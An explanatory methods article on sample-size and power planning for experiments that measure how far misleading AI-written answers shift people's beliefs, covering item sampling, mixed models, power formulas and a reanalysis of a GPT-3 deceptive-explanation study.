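# How many AI answers and how many readers an experiment on misleading AI output needs

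## Why the AI answers in an experiment are a sample

Experiments on misleading AI output measure how far text written by an AI system can move people towards believing something false. The system is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a written request (the prompt). Some of what these models write is false, sometimes by accident and sometimes because somebody instructed the model to mislead. The main result is usually one number, the average change in belief, with a margin of error. The reliability of that number depends on both how many people took part and how many different AI answers they read. Adding people is easy, but it doesn't make up for having too few answers.

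### The basic experiment

A participant, or *reader*, first reports a belief, such as how likely they think a headline is to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then randomly assigns the reader to see a misleading AI answer about the headline, an honest one, or none. Afterwards, the reader reports their belief again.

The *belief shift* is the change in readers' beliefs that misleading output causes compared with honest output or none. Suppose that readers move an average of 8 points towards a falsehood after a misleading answer, 3 points away from it after an honest answer, and 1 point towards it after no answer. The belief shift is then 11 points compared with the honest answer and 7 compared with no answer. The first figure is larger because it includes the good that an honest answer would have done, so a belief shift means little unless the researcher names the comparison.

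An *item* is one question, headline or topic together with the AI answer or answers written for it. Psychologists also call it a stimulus. Many experiments use a *crossed design*, in which each reader sees many items and many readers see the same items. Some items mislead people more than others, and the *item spread* is the standard deviation, across items, of the true belief shift each item causes. Some readers are also easier to mislead than others, and the *reader spread* is the same quantity across readers. The true shift is the shift an experiment would measure if there were no measurement noise.

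### Six questions and a seventh

In an invented experiment, each of six questions has one misleading and one honest answer. The true shifts in belief are +14, +9, −2, +1, 0 and −4. Two of the misleading answers work well, two have little or no effect, and two backfire slightly, leaving readers nearer the truth than the honest answers did.

The six numbers have a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of about 7.0. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of six gives a standard error across questions of about 2.9. The usual 95 per cent interval for six observations runs from roughly −4 to +10 points. On this evidence, misleading answers to questions of this kind might have a sizeable average effect or none.

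Suppose, for illustration, that individual readers' changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each version of each question's answer gets its own group of readers. With 100 readers per group (1,200 in all), each question's shift has a standard error of 2.8 points. With 10,000 per group (120,000 in all), that falls to 0.28, and the average of the six questions has a standard error of 0.12. A researcher who calculates the margin of error from readers alone would report a shift of 3.0 points, give or take 0.2, and call the result overwhelming.

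The evidence is overwhelming for those six questions. For questions in general, the standard error has to include both the noise from readers and the variation between questions, so a hundred times as many readers lowers it only from 3.1 to 2.9. The extra readers also do little to predict the shift for the seventh question. None of the 120,000 readers has seen the answer to it, and if shifts follow a bell curve, its shift could plausibly lie anywhere between −16 and +22. If the researcher had written only the last four questions, the mean would have been −1.25, and adding readers would only have made the estimate of that mean more precise.

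This limits how much a study gains from recruiting more readers. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. As researchers add readers to a fixed number of AI answers, power rises and then levels off at a *power ceiling*, the highest power the study can reach with those answers.

### Fixed and random factors

Both margins of error in the example are correct, but they apply to different claims. A factor is anything in an experiment that takes several values, or levels, such as the question, the reader or the model. A factor is *fixed* if the conclusion covers only the levels tested. It is *random* if the tested levels stand for a larger population to which the researcher wants to extend the conclusion. The narrow margin of 0.2 applies when the questions are treated as fixed, and the wide one applies when they are treated as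 random. "Random" here describes how the questions are used in the conclusion; whether researchers must also draw them by lot is a separate dispute.

Sometimes it is right to treat the set of answers or questions in a test as fixed. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the only aim is to know those questions. Similarly, a company that shows every customer the same stored answer about refunds could test only that answer. But a paper that concludes that "AI explanations" mislead people is also making a claim about explanations that nobody in the study read. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction for tests of AI systems in its AI 800-3 report (2026). According to Executive Gov's summary of that report, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized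 accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. NIST notes that evaluators who simply average question scores may not make clear which of the two they mean.

Researchers already accept this reasoning when the units are living things. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, imagine a tester who feeds two recipes to cats, two meals a day for 28 days, and finds that the 56 measurements tend to favour recipe 2. Only seven cats took part, and each has its own tastes, so the tester has much less evidence about cats in general than 56 separate animals would have given. Similarly, an experiment that puts six questions to 120,000 readers gives limited evidence about questions in general, because it samples only six of them.

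### Clark's 1973 argument about words

Half a century ago, psychologists who study language debated whether the words in an experiment should be treated as a sample. A typical experiment compares two kinds of words, such as common and rare ones, by timing how fast people recognise them. Researchers treated the participants as a sample of people but the words as if no others existed. Clark (1973) criticised this habit in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, building on work by Coleman (1964). Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explained in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* that there are too many possible words and sentences for any experiment to include them all, so the materials must be a sample. AI answers are also made of sentences, so the answers in an experiment are a sample too.

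A test that ignores differences between words raises the *false-positive rate*, the probability of declaring an effect when the true average effect is zero. Locker, Hoffman and Bovaird (2007) explain in *On the Use of Multilevel Modeling as an Alternative to Items Analysis* that some of these differences will fall between the two conditions by accident of selection, and the test will attribute them to the treatment. Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. With the usual intended rate of 5 per cent, that would mean a false positive at least half the time when there is no average effect.

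Clark's remedy was a test that counts participants and words as random together. It comes in an approximate form that anyone can compute by hand. An F statistic compares the size of an effect with the noise around it. Call it F₁ when the noise is the variation between participants and F₂ when it is the variation between words. Then

min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂).

However large F₁ becomes, min F′ stays below F₂. Strong evidence across people cannot make up for weak evidence across words.

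Locker and colleagues analysed a real experiment in which 38 students responded to 39 words, to test whether the frequency of similar-sounding words affects recognition. Across students, F₁ was 16.1, with a p value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) below 0.0003. Across words, F₂ was 5.3. Combining the two gave a min F′ of 4.0, with a p value of 0.053. The result looked clear across students alone but became borderline when the analysis of the same data also accounted for variation among words.

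The min F′ formula is conservative, and Forster and Dickinson found it very conservative when items differ little. Researchers now have a better tool, the *mixed model*, which is a regression that estimates average effects together with the variation between readers and between items. On Locker's data it gave an F of 5.4 and a p value of about 0.03, which is lower than the p value from min F′ but still far above 0.0003.

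Even a mixed model can give too many false positives if it leaves out how the effect varies between headlines. Experiments on misleading answers usually show the same question with a misleading answer to some readers and an honest answer to others. If everyone finds one headline more believable than another, that difference cancels because it is present on both sides of the comparison. But the misleading answer works on some headlines and fails on others, like the +14 and the −4 above, and this variation does not cancel. The model needs a term for it (a "random slope"). Barr and colleagues found that models with terms only for the overall level of each reader or item can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates. So when a paper reports "a mixed model with random effects for items", the reader still has to check whether those effects include a random slope for the misleading answer.

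None of this became routine outside the study of language. Nearly forty years after Clark, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reported that analyses in social and cognitive psychology seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli.

### Topic, question, prompt, model and text

An AI answer, unlike a word in Clark's experiments, results from a series of choices, each of which could have been different. The researcher picks a topic, a question within it, a model, and a prompt that instructs the model to mislead. The model then generates its words partly at random, so a second run with the same prompt would produce a different text.

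| Layer | Example | Static design | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Sunscreen safety | Same for every reader of the item | Same, unless readers choose it |
| Question | Does sunscreen cause cancer? | Same | Opening question often the same, follow-ups differ |
| Prompt | An instruction to argue for the false answer | Same | Researcher's instruction the same, readers' messages differ |
| Model | One commercial chatbot | Same | Same |
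| Text | The 150 words from one run | Same | New for every reader |

In a static design, the researcher generates the answers in advance and shows them unchanged. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, contrasts this traditional use of uniform materials with the interactive, personalised materials that models make possible. In a conversation, the model writes a new text for each reader. A thousand conversations about sunscreen contain a thousand texts, so a clumsy or brilliant one affects only one reader. The ordinary margin of error covers this variation between texts. But the experiment still has only one topic, and if people are unusually easy to mislead about sunscreen, that bias affects every conversation.

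*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which studies AI models as graders of other models' output, treats items and prompt wordings as random because others might equally well have come up. It treats the model as fixed because researchers choose a model on purpose and generally do not want to generalise to a population of models. That is sensible for grading, but it fits belief experiments only when researchers limit their conclusion to the model they tested. A claim that "AI" misleads people by so many points is about models in general, so an experiment that tests one model has a sample size of one for that claim.

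Variation among AI answers is easy to overlook, but it has been measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 prompts each and ran every combination 100 times. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model accounted for 41 per cent of the variance, the prompt for 36 per cent, and rerunning the same model on the same prompt for 11 per cent. For the number of ideas, reruns accounted for 34 per cent and the prompt for 4 per cent. Haase and colleagues compare judging a prompt by a single output to Clark's fallacy. The percentages will not carry over to belief shifts. The task was to think of uses for a plastic bottle, and all ten prompts concerned the same bottle, so by the standard of this section the study has one item.

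Rerunning a model also cannot replace writing new questions. Wang distinguishes the noise caused by regenerating answers from the noise caused by sampling questions, and gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the gap of two will reappear on every rerun. But a new set of 100 questions would typically change either score by about 5.

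With only one text per question, an experimenter cannot tell the two kinds of variation apart. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in wording, has the same problem because, with one run per version of a question, its figure for wording includes any randomness between runs. In a belief experiment, the item spread includes both differences between questions and chance differences between their texts. The margin of error is still valid if each question has its own text, but the researcher cannot tell from the data whether writing more texts per question would help.

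### When one answer stands for a whole category

A finding that holds for six questions may not hold for all of them. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argued in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using a single stimulus per category also threatens construct validity, meaning that the researcher may be wrong about what the experiment measured. One of their examples is a study in which participants watch either a man or a woman give the same speech. Any difference in persuasion could come from gender or from anything else that distinguishes that man from that woman. They wrote that the functional sample size is one, regardless of how many people watch.

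Suppose a researcher wants to know whether invented statistics mislead people more than the omission of key facts does. The researcher tests one AI answer of each kind, using a made-up cancer figure about sunscreen and a lopsided account of a pension scheme. In this hypothetical experiment with two thousand readers, the sunscreen answer shifts beliefs by 12 points and the pension answer by 4. The gap may be due to the kind of deception, but it may also be due to people having firmer views on pensions, or to the sunscreen text being shorter and better written. The researcher has established only that this sunscreen answer misled people more than this pension answer, which is too little to support a general conclusion about invented statistics and omissions.

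Wells and Windschitl exempt designs in which the same stimulus appears in every condition. In the basic experiment, that exemption covers only the question, which is the same for the misleading and the honest answer. The answers are different texts, and the misleading one may also be longer, more fluent or more confident. Using several pairs of texts would let such chance differences average out. If the misleading answers are longer in every pair, though, more pairs will not help, and the researcher has to match the lengths.

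More readers can make matters worse. Wells and colleagues had earlier shown mock jurors 42 witnesses (14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults) and found far more variation within each age group than between the groups. Wells and Windschitl then raised the adults' credibility scores so that adults were more credible on average and about half of the two ranges overlapped. A researcher who picked one child and one adult at random would still pick a more credible child 10.7 per cent of the time. With 71 per cent overlap, the figure is nearly 23 per cent. In those cases, adding jurors would make the reversed result more statistically significant.

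Even trained psychologists often overlook the need for more than one example of each category a study compares. Wells and Windschitl e-mailed psychologists a description of a fictional study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions, and asked them to list the study's flaws. Fewer than 15 per cent of the faculty members pointed out that the study needed more men and women. When the description named the pair Frank and Judy, 63 per cent did. Few of those who spotted the flaw suggested how many people to add, and those who did almost always said one or two.

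## Calculating how many answers and readers are needed

A researcher planning an experiment on misleading answers has to predict its margin of error before anyone reads the answers. A short formula calculates the margin from three standard deviations (the reader spread, the item spread, and the noise in a single response) and three counts (readers, items, and items per reader). The mixed model defines the standard deviations.

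### The mixed model, term by term

Suppose each reader sees a question once, with either its misleading or its honest answer, and half of each question's readers get each version. Let y be the belief the reader then reports, in points towards the falsehood. Let x be +½ for a misleading answer and −½ for an honest one. The model is

y = b₀ + R₀ + I₀ + (b₁ + R₁ + I₁) × x + e

| Term | Meaning | Standard deviation |
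|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Average belief in the falsehoods, midway between the two versions | None, a single number |
| R₀ | How much more than average this reader believes falsehoods, whichever answers they see | Not needed in this design |
| I₀ | How much more believable than average this falsehood is, whichever answer comes with it | Not needed in this design |
| b₁ | The average belief shift, which the experiment is trying to measure | None, a single number |
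| R₁ | How far this reader's shift departs from the average | w, the reader spread |
| I₁ | How far this item's shift departs from the average | t, the item spread |
| e | Everything else that affects this one response | s, the residual |

R₀ and I₀ are *random intercepts*, and R₁ and I₁ are *random slopes*. The model treats each as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. In the earlier six-question example, if the average shift across all such questions were 3 points, I₁ would be +11 for the question with a shift of +14 and −7 for the one with a shift of −4.

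In the statistical language R, with the lme4 package, the whole model takes one line:

```
lmer(belief ~ version + (1 + version | reader) + (1 + version | item), data = d)
```

The data file has one row per response, with `version` coded as +½ or −½. Inside each bracket, `1` adds an intercept and `version` adds a slope, and both vary across the variable named after the bar. The coefficient for `version` is the estimated average shift.

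*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) sets out a fuller model, with extra terms for how a particular reader reacts to a particular item. A researcher can estimate all of those terms only if the same reader responds to the same item several times in each version. That isn't feasible here, because a reader who has seen a misleading answer can't respond to it again as if it were new. The extra terms therefore become part of the residual, which is one reason to expect s to be large.

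### Random slopes and the trouble with few items

The slope for items is the part of that line people most often leave out. The "catastrophically high" false-positive rates mentioned earlier come from simulations by Barr and colleagues, in which 24 participants responded to 12 or 24 items and the true average effect was zero. Models with intercepts alone gave false positives in 44 per cent of the experiments with 12 items and 50 per cent of those with 24. Models with slopes gave them in about 6 per cent, close to the intended 5. The intercept-only models did worse with more items because the extra data shrank their reported margin of error while the variation they omitted still affected the results.

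Barr and colleagues advised including every slope that the design allows. Few researchers did so at the time. Of 20 papers with mixed models that they examined in a leading journal of language research, six used only intercepts, six did not say what they used, and three included the full set of slopes.

Templates for research on AI can lead to the same mistake. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) prints a model of this kind with intercepts only, and advises readers in a note underneath to add slopes where the condition varies within items. The condition nearly always varies within items in an experiment on misleading answers, so anyone who copies the code without adding slopes will get a margin of error that is too small.

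A serious objection to including every slope is that it can reduce power. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions, with an effect that was the same for every person and item. The full model detected the effect 36 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the model with intercepts alone. The full model's false-positive rate was only 3 per cent, so the test was stricter than intended. They recommend starting from the full model and dropping terms that the data do not support, with a lenient threshold for keeping a term.

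This seems right for effects that barely vary between items, but it's risky for misleading answers. Keeping an unnecessary slope reduced power by about 9 percentage points in that simulation, whereas dropping a necessary one can produce a false positive most of the time. With few items, it's also hard to tell from the data whether a slope is necessary. Barr and colleagues point out that a test for whether slopes vary will often miss real variation in a small sample.

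With an item spread of 8 points, a residual of 25, and 50 readers who each answer six questions, the noise in each question's measured shift has a variance of about 50, compared with 64 for the real variation between questions. In about 18 per cent of such experiments, the six measured shifts will be so close together that noise alone could account for all of their scatter. The software will then estimate the item spread as zero, and the analysis will treat the questions as fixed even though the researcher typed in the correct formula.

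Using the full model doesn't fix this. When Matuschek and colleagues cut their simulation to 30 people and 10 items, the full model gave too many false positives over much of the range they tried. Lin suggests that statistical models of this type need about 20 clusters (groups of related responses) for stable estimates of variance, and that with fewer than about five the results are essentially descriptive. These thresholds are rough, and Lin's clusters are mostly AI models or sessions with them, but the same problem arises with items.

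With very few items and many readers, a simpler analysis is safer. The researcher calculates one shift per question and runs an ordinary t test on the six or ten shifts. This test cannot estimate the item spread as zero unless the shifts are identical.

When the software fails to find a solution, Barr and colleagues advise against falling back on a model with only random intercepts. Dropping the correlation between intercepts and slopes is much less harmful, and in their simulations the false-positive rate was then about 6 per cent. In lme4, replacing `|` with `||` drops the correlation if `version` is a number.

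### The standard error of the average shift

The same standard deviations give the margin of error in advance. Let p be the number of readers, q the number of items, and m the number of items each reader sees. The squared standard error of the average shift is

SE² = w²/p + t²/q + 4s²/(pm)

The formula follows from a result in Judd and colleagues' paper, but their coding differs. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, two units apart, so their slope is half the difference between conditions. The standard deviations of their slopes are likewise half as large, w/2 for readers and t/2 for items. For a design in which every reader sees every item in one version, they give the standard error of the difference as

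2 × √( s²/(pq) + (w/2)²/p + (t/2)²/q )

Squaring this turns the 2 into a 4, which cancels the halves in the reader and item terms and leaves 4s²/(pq) + w²/p + t²/q. If each reader sees only m of the q items, there are pm responses, and replacing pq with pm gives the formula above.

It is also easy to derive directly. Each reader contributes one draw of R₁, so averaging over p readers gives a variance of w²/p. Each item contributes one draw of I₁, so averaging over q items gives t²/q. The residual affects two averages, one for misleading answers and one for honest answers, each over pm/2 responses. It contributes a variance of 2s²/(pm) to each average, and these add up to 4s²/(pm) in the difference between them.

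The intercepts drop out because the design is balanced. Differences in believability between falsehoods cancel, as before. Differences in gullibility between readers also cancel, because each reader sees five misleading answers and five honest ones, so gullibility affects both sides of the comparison equally. The formula also assumes that each item gets about the same number of readers.

The difference in coding matters when using Judd and colleagues' web calculator for power. A reader or item spread of 8 points means a slope variance of 4² = 16 in their units. Entering 8² = 64 for the items implies an item spread of 16 points, which quadruples the number of items the study seems to need.

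### A worked example

For illustration, we assume a reader spread of 8 points, an item spread of 8 points, a residual of 25 points, and a true average shift of 3 points on the scale from 0 to 100.

With six items and an unlimited number of readers, the terms with p in them vanish and SE² is 64/6, or 10.7. The standard error is then 3.3 points, which is larger than the shift the experiment is meant to detect. Because the item spread is estimated from only six numbers, the average shift must also exceed 2.57 standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. The power is about 12 per cent, which is the maximum for six items. It is already about 10 per cent with 100 readers who answer all six questions, and about 11 per cent with 1,000.

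If such a study finds a significant effect, the estimate will usually be much too big. With a measured item spread of 8 points, the average of the six shifts would have to reach about 8.4 points to count as significant, nearly three times the true value.

The ceiling on power rises with the number of items. With unlimited readers, power is about 36 per cent for 20 items, 51 per cent for 30 and 96 per cent for 100. Judd and colleagues write that the ceiling surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will eventually give adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis of research on how people judge deception, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets (items). Under the assumptions used here, the ceiling for 12 items is about 22 per cent.

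For 80 per cent power, the true shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 bring the expected result up to the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 put it far enough above to pass four times in five. A shift of 3 points therefore needs a standard error of no more than 1.07, or an SE² of no more than 1.147. The items alone contribute 64/q to SE², so q must be at least 56 even with unlimited readers. This figure uses the normal distribution, and an exact calculation with the t distribution gives 58.

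In general, the minimum number of items is

q = 7.85 × (t / shift)²

The number of items needed depends only on the ratio of the item spread to the average shift, so it is the same on any belief scale. Halving the shift the study must detect quadruples the number of items. In this example, detecting a shift of 1.5 points requires at least 224 items.

Nobody should plan for the minimum, since it assumes unlimited readers. Suppose each reader sees 10 items, five in each version. Each reader then contributes w² + 4s²/m = 64 + 250 = 314 to the variance, and the number of readers needed is

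p = 314 / (1.147 − 64/q)

With 100 items the denominator is 0.507, and the study needs about 620 readers. With 200 items the denominator is 0.827, and the study needs about 380 readers. With 60 items, just above the minimum, the study would need several thousand readers. Allowing for the t distribution adds a few per cent to the numbers of readers for 100 and 200 items.

The plan with 200 items gives each question only about 19 readers, nine or ten per version. That is enough to measure the average shift across questions, because the errors for different questions largely cancel. It is far too few to measure the shift for any one question, because the residual alone would give that estimate a standard error of more than 11 points. A researcher who also wants to know which questions mislead people most needs many more readers per question.

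Readers do not have to see every item. According to *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*, simulations indicate that detecting smaller effects may take more than 100 stimuli, and showing that many to each participant can cause fatigue that spoils the responses. Showing each person a subset avoids this. Judd and colleagues give an example with 30 participants who each respond 15 times. The study covers 15 items if everyone sees the same ones, 45 if three groups of ten each see their own set, and 450 if every participant sees a separate set.

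They also show that, for the same number of responses, giving every participant different items always yields more power than giving everyone the same ones. This design also removes the ceiling on power, because every new reader adds new items. In the example here, about 280 readers with 10 questions each would be enough if no two readers shared a question, but somebody would have to prepare 2,800 questions.

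### How the answer depends on the item spread

The item spread, t, is the least certain of the assumed values, and the result is very sensitive to it. The table changes only t and keeps the other assumptions fixed (a reader spread of 8, a residual of 25, a shift of 3 and 10 items per reader).

| Item spread t | Power ceiling with 6 items | Minimum items for 80% power | Readers needed with 100 items | Readers needed with 200 items |
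|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 32% | 14 | 320 | 295 |
| 8 points | 12% | 56 | 620 | 380 |
| 12 points | 8% | 126 | Impossible | 740 |

The minimum numbers of items are based on the normal distribution. Using the t distribution instead adds two items to each. Six items are too few in every row, even when the item spread is barely larger than the shift.

When the item spread is uncertain, it is better to err towards more items and fewer readers. Suppose a researcher assumes a spread of 8 and runs the study with 100 items and 620 readers. If the true spread is 4, the power is about 95 per cent instead of 80. If it is 12, the power is about 57 per cent, and no number of extra readers could raise it to 80. At that spread, the study with 200 items and 380 readers would have a power of about 67 per cent, and extra readers could raise it to 80.

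As a rule of thumb, Judd and colleagues suggest adding to whichever sample is smaller when readers and items vary about equally. With six items and 1,000 readers who see all of them, SE² is 11.1. Adding ten readers leaves it at 11.1, while adding ten items lowers it to about 4.5, even if each reader still sees only six.

A researcher can also reduce the item spread by choosing questions that resemble one another. Judd and colleagues mention that researchers who study faces often edit out facial hair and other peculiarities for this reason. Using similar questions also narrows the conclusion. An experiment with 60 very similar questions about vaccine side effects might easily reach 80 per cent power, but its result would apply only to questions about vaccine side effects.

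### Designs that lose the balance

The formula applies only when every reader sees both kinds of answer and every question appears with both. Many experiments break one of these conditions, and how many more answers and readers they need depends heavily on which one they break.

Some researchers give each reader only misleading answers or only honest ones. This prevents readers from comparing the two and guessing the purpose of the study. But each reader's gullibility then affects only one side of the comparison, so R₀ no longer cancels. If its standard deviation is 10 points (another assumed value), it adds 4 × 10² = 400 to each reader's contribution of 314. The study with 100 items then needs about 1,400 readers instead of 620, but the minimum number of items stays at 56.

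Using different questions for the misleading and the honest answers is far worse, because I₀ no longer cancels. If some falsehoods are more believable than others, that difference mixes with the effect of the answers. With a standard deviation of 10 points for I₀, the variance between items rises from 64 to 464 and the minimum number of items from 56 to 405. Judd and colleagues recommend using the same items in both conditions wherever possible. This is nearly always possible for AI answers, because a model can write a misleading and an honest answer to the same question.

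### False positives when the analysis ignores items

The same numbers show what goes wrong when a researcher uses too few items and an analysis that overlooks the problem. Suppose 1,000 readers each answer the same six questions, and the true average shift across all questions of that kind is zero. The analysis allows for differences between readers and in how believable the questions are in general, but it has no slope for items, so it doesn't let the shift vary from question to question.

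In this analysis, SE² is 64/1,000 + 2,500/6,000, or 0.48, which gives a standard error of 0.69 points, so any average shift beyond 1.36 points counts as significant. Adding the omitted 64/6 for items to SE² gives the true standard error, 3.34 points. If misleading answers have no effect on average, the measured average shift will still be more than 1.36 points from zero about 68 per cent of the time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the answers shift beliefs or that they backfire.

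Recruiting more readers raises the false-positive rate, from about 27 per cent with 100 readers to about 90 per cent with 10,000. Using more items helps, but an analysis that wrongly ignores the variation between items still gives a false positive about 19 per cent of the time with 100 items and 620 readers who see 10 each.

Repeating the study with new readers would not expose the error. If the six questions happen to average +4 points, they will average +4 again with another thousand readers. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore argues that a replication should use a new sample of stimuli, and often a larger one. Its example is the "risky shift", the finding that groups take bigger risks than individuals do. Studies of it relied almost entirely on one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

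### Where to get an estimate of the item spread

The sample-size calculations in existing studies of AI persuasion are little help. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) used a standard program, G*Power, to arrive at 731 participants, based on an effect size, five groups, one covariate, a significance level and a target power of 95 per cent. The calculation doesn't include variation between topics, so it can't show whether the study has enough topics, though 731 people may be enough to detect an effect on the ones it used.

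*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) based its sample size on a pilot in which beliefs changed by an average of 0.91 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.43. The researchers calculated that they needed 500 people in each of four groups, but said they had no scientific justification for the smallest effect they chose to detect. The 1.43 also cannot be used as the spread between items, because a single standard deviation across responses combines variation from readers, topics and noise.

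The variation between studies that meta-analyses report is also an unreliable estimate of t. It could be far larger than the item spread within any one study, because it includes other differences between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the model, conversation design, domain, text length and outcome measure as sources of this variation. The variation between studies could also be smaller than the item spread. If two studies each average over 50 topics, their results may agree closely even though the topics within each differ widely.

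The calculation requires an estimate of how much a treatment's effect varies, and even a published breakdown of variance may not include one. Judd and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26 per cent of the variance, differences between judges for 15 per cent, and individual taste in particular faces for 33 per cent. The experiment had no second condition, so it can't show how much a treatment's effect varies. The 26 per cent corresponds to I₀, because it reflects how much the faces differ in attractiveness, much as falsehoods differ in believability.

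The best source is the raw data from an earlier experiment with many items, provided that the file records which item each response belongs to. A planner can run the line of R code given earlier on this data to get the standard deviation of the slope for items. That number is t if the original researchers coded the conditions as 0 and 1. If they used −1 and +1, t is twice that number. Barr and colleagues ask authors to publish these estimates routinely, which would save later planners from obtaining the data. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* is an R tutorial that covers planning from published data, finding the number of stimuli needed, and planning with no data. In its method, the researcher simulates many experiments from assumed values, analyses each one, and counts how often the effect is significant.

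An earlier experiment is informative only if its items resemble the new ones. The item spread for short answers to trivia questions may differ considerably from the spread for long answers about medicine, and changing the model or prompt could also alter it.

### What a pilot can and cannot tell

Without suitable data, most researchers run a pilot. If 60 readers answer six questions each, their 360 responses are enough to estimate the residual to within about 10 per cent, and they also show whether people understand the questions. But with only six items, the pilot can't measure the item spread, however many people take part.

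The six shifts in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 7.0 points. If shifts follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval for the true item spread runs from 4.4 to 17.1 points. For an average shift of 3 points, the minimum number of items could be anywhere from 17 to about 256. A pilot with 30 items and the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to between 5.6 and 9.4 points, and the minimum to between 27 and 77 items. That range is still wide, but a researcher could plan for 77 items.

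All of this assumes that the pilot measures each item's shift perfectly, but noise from readers makes the items look more different than they are. With a residual of 25 points and 50 readers per question, noise alone would give the measured shifts a standard deviation of about 7 points, even if every question had the same true shift. A true item spread of 8 would look like nearly 11. A planner who uses the spread of the measured shifts without correcting for this noise will overestimate t. The mixed model subtracts the noise, but with so few items it can subtract too much, which is why it sometimes estimates t as zero.

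*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a more modest use of a pilot, in which 35 people answered five questions each to give a rough idea of how often people answered correctly. The researchers knew the estimates for single questions would be unreliable but hoped the average would be better. They then simulated the full experiment 1,000 times with assumed effects and found that asking each person 10 questions instead of five was an efficient way to gain power. A pilot of that size can support this kind of choice, which depends mainly on the average and the noise, but the researchers could not have used it to estimate how much the effect of persuasion varies between questions.

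A researcher who has only a small pilot should therefore repeat the calculation for several values of the item spread, including one well above the pilot's estimate. The researcher could also run the main study in two stages, using the first 50 or so items to estimate the item spread and decide how many more to write. The plan should set the rule for this decision in advance and base it on the spread alone, because adding items until the average shift becomes significant would raise the false-positive rate again.

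## A fixed set of deceptive explanations: 28 headlines and 1,192 readers

We can try these calculations on a real experiment with many readers and few texts. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 belief ratings from 1,192 people in the United States for *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. They used 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

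### What readers saw and how far they moved

Each reader rated 20 statements on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict and the reader could revise the rating. The experiment randomly assigned each reader to headlines or trivia, and to bare verdicts ("This is TRUE") or verdicts with a short explanation. Every reader got about half honest and half deceptive verdicts, so differences in gullibility largely cancel out when comparing honest verdicts with deceptive ones. Comparisons between explanations and bare verdicts lack this advantage because different readers saw each. For headlines, 300 readers saw explanations and 289 saw bare verdicts.

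The regression coefficients for headlines give these average ratings after the verdict:

| Headlines and feedback | Honest | Deceptive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines, bare verdict | 1.68 | 2.39 | +0.71 |
| False headlines, with explanation | 1.61 | 2.64 | +1.03 |
| True headlines, bare verdict | 3.62 | 2.61 | −1.01 |
| True headlines, with explanation | 3.77 | 2.36 | −1.41 |

One point on this slider equals 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On that scale, a false verdict without an explanation shifted beliefs by 18 points on false headlines and 25 on true ones, compared with an honest verdict. With explanations, the shifts were 26 and 35 points. After deceptive explanations, readers believed the false headlines (2.64 on the slider) more than the true ones (2.36).

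The explanations themselves added 0.32 to the shift on false headlines (8 points, p = 0.009) and 0.40 to the shift on true ones (10 points). Danry and colleagues quote coefficients of −1.72 and −0.72 for true headlines. These are differences between the effect on true headlines and the effect on false ones, so each has to be added to the corresponding coefficient for false headlines to give the effect on true headlines.

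The title's claim that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones rests on a different measure, which is how far a reader's rating moved in either direction. Deceptive explanations moved ratings further than honest ones, by 0.29 on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, and the scale may explain part of the difference for false headlines. The published figures imply that readers' ratings of those headlines started at about 2.0, so an honest explanation could lower a rating by 1 point at most, while a deceptive one could raise it by 3.

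For false statements in the trivia half, bare false verdicts worked even better (+1.19), but explanations added almost nothing (0.01, p = 0.94). Danry and colleagues may be right to suggest that people need less convincing about trivia because less is at stake, but the data hardly establish that the two halves differ. The gap between 0.32 and 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.19, so it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

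### From 400 explanations to 56

Danry and colleagues selected the 56 headline explanations from 400 that GPT-3 generated. They first gave GPT-3 12 examples of the style they wanted, taken from a dataset of 12,836 political statements with explanations from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For each of 40 headlines, GPT-3 then completed "This is TRUE because..." five times and "This is FALSE because..." five times.

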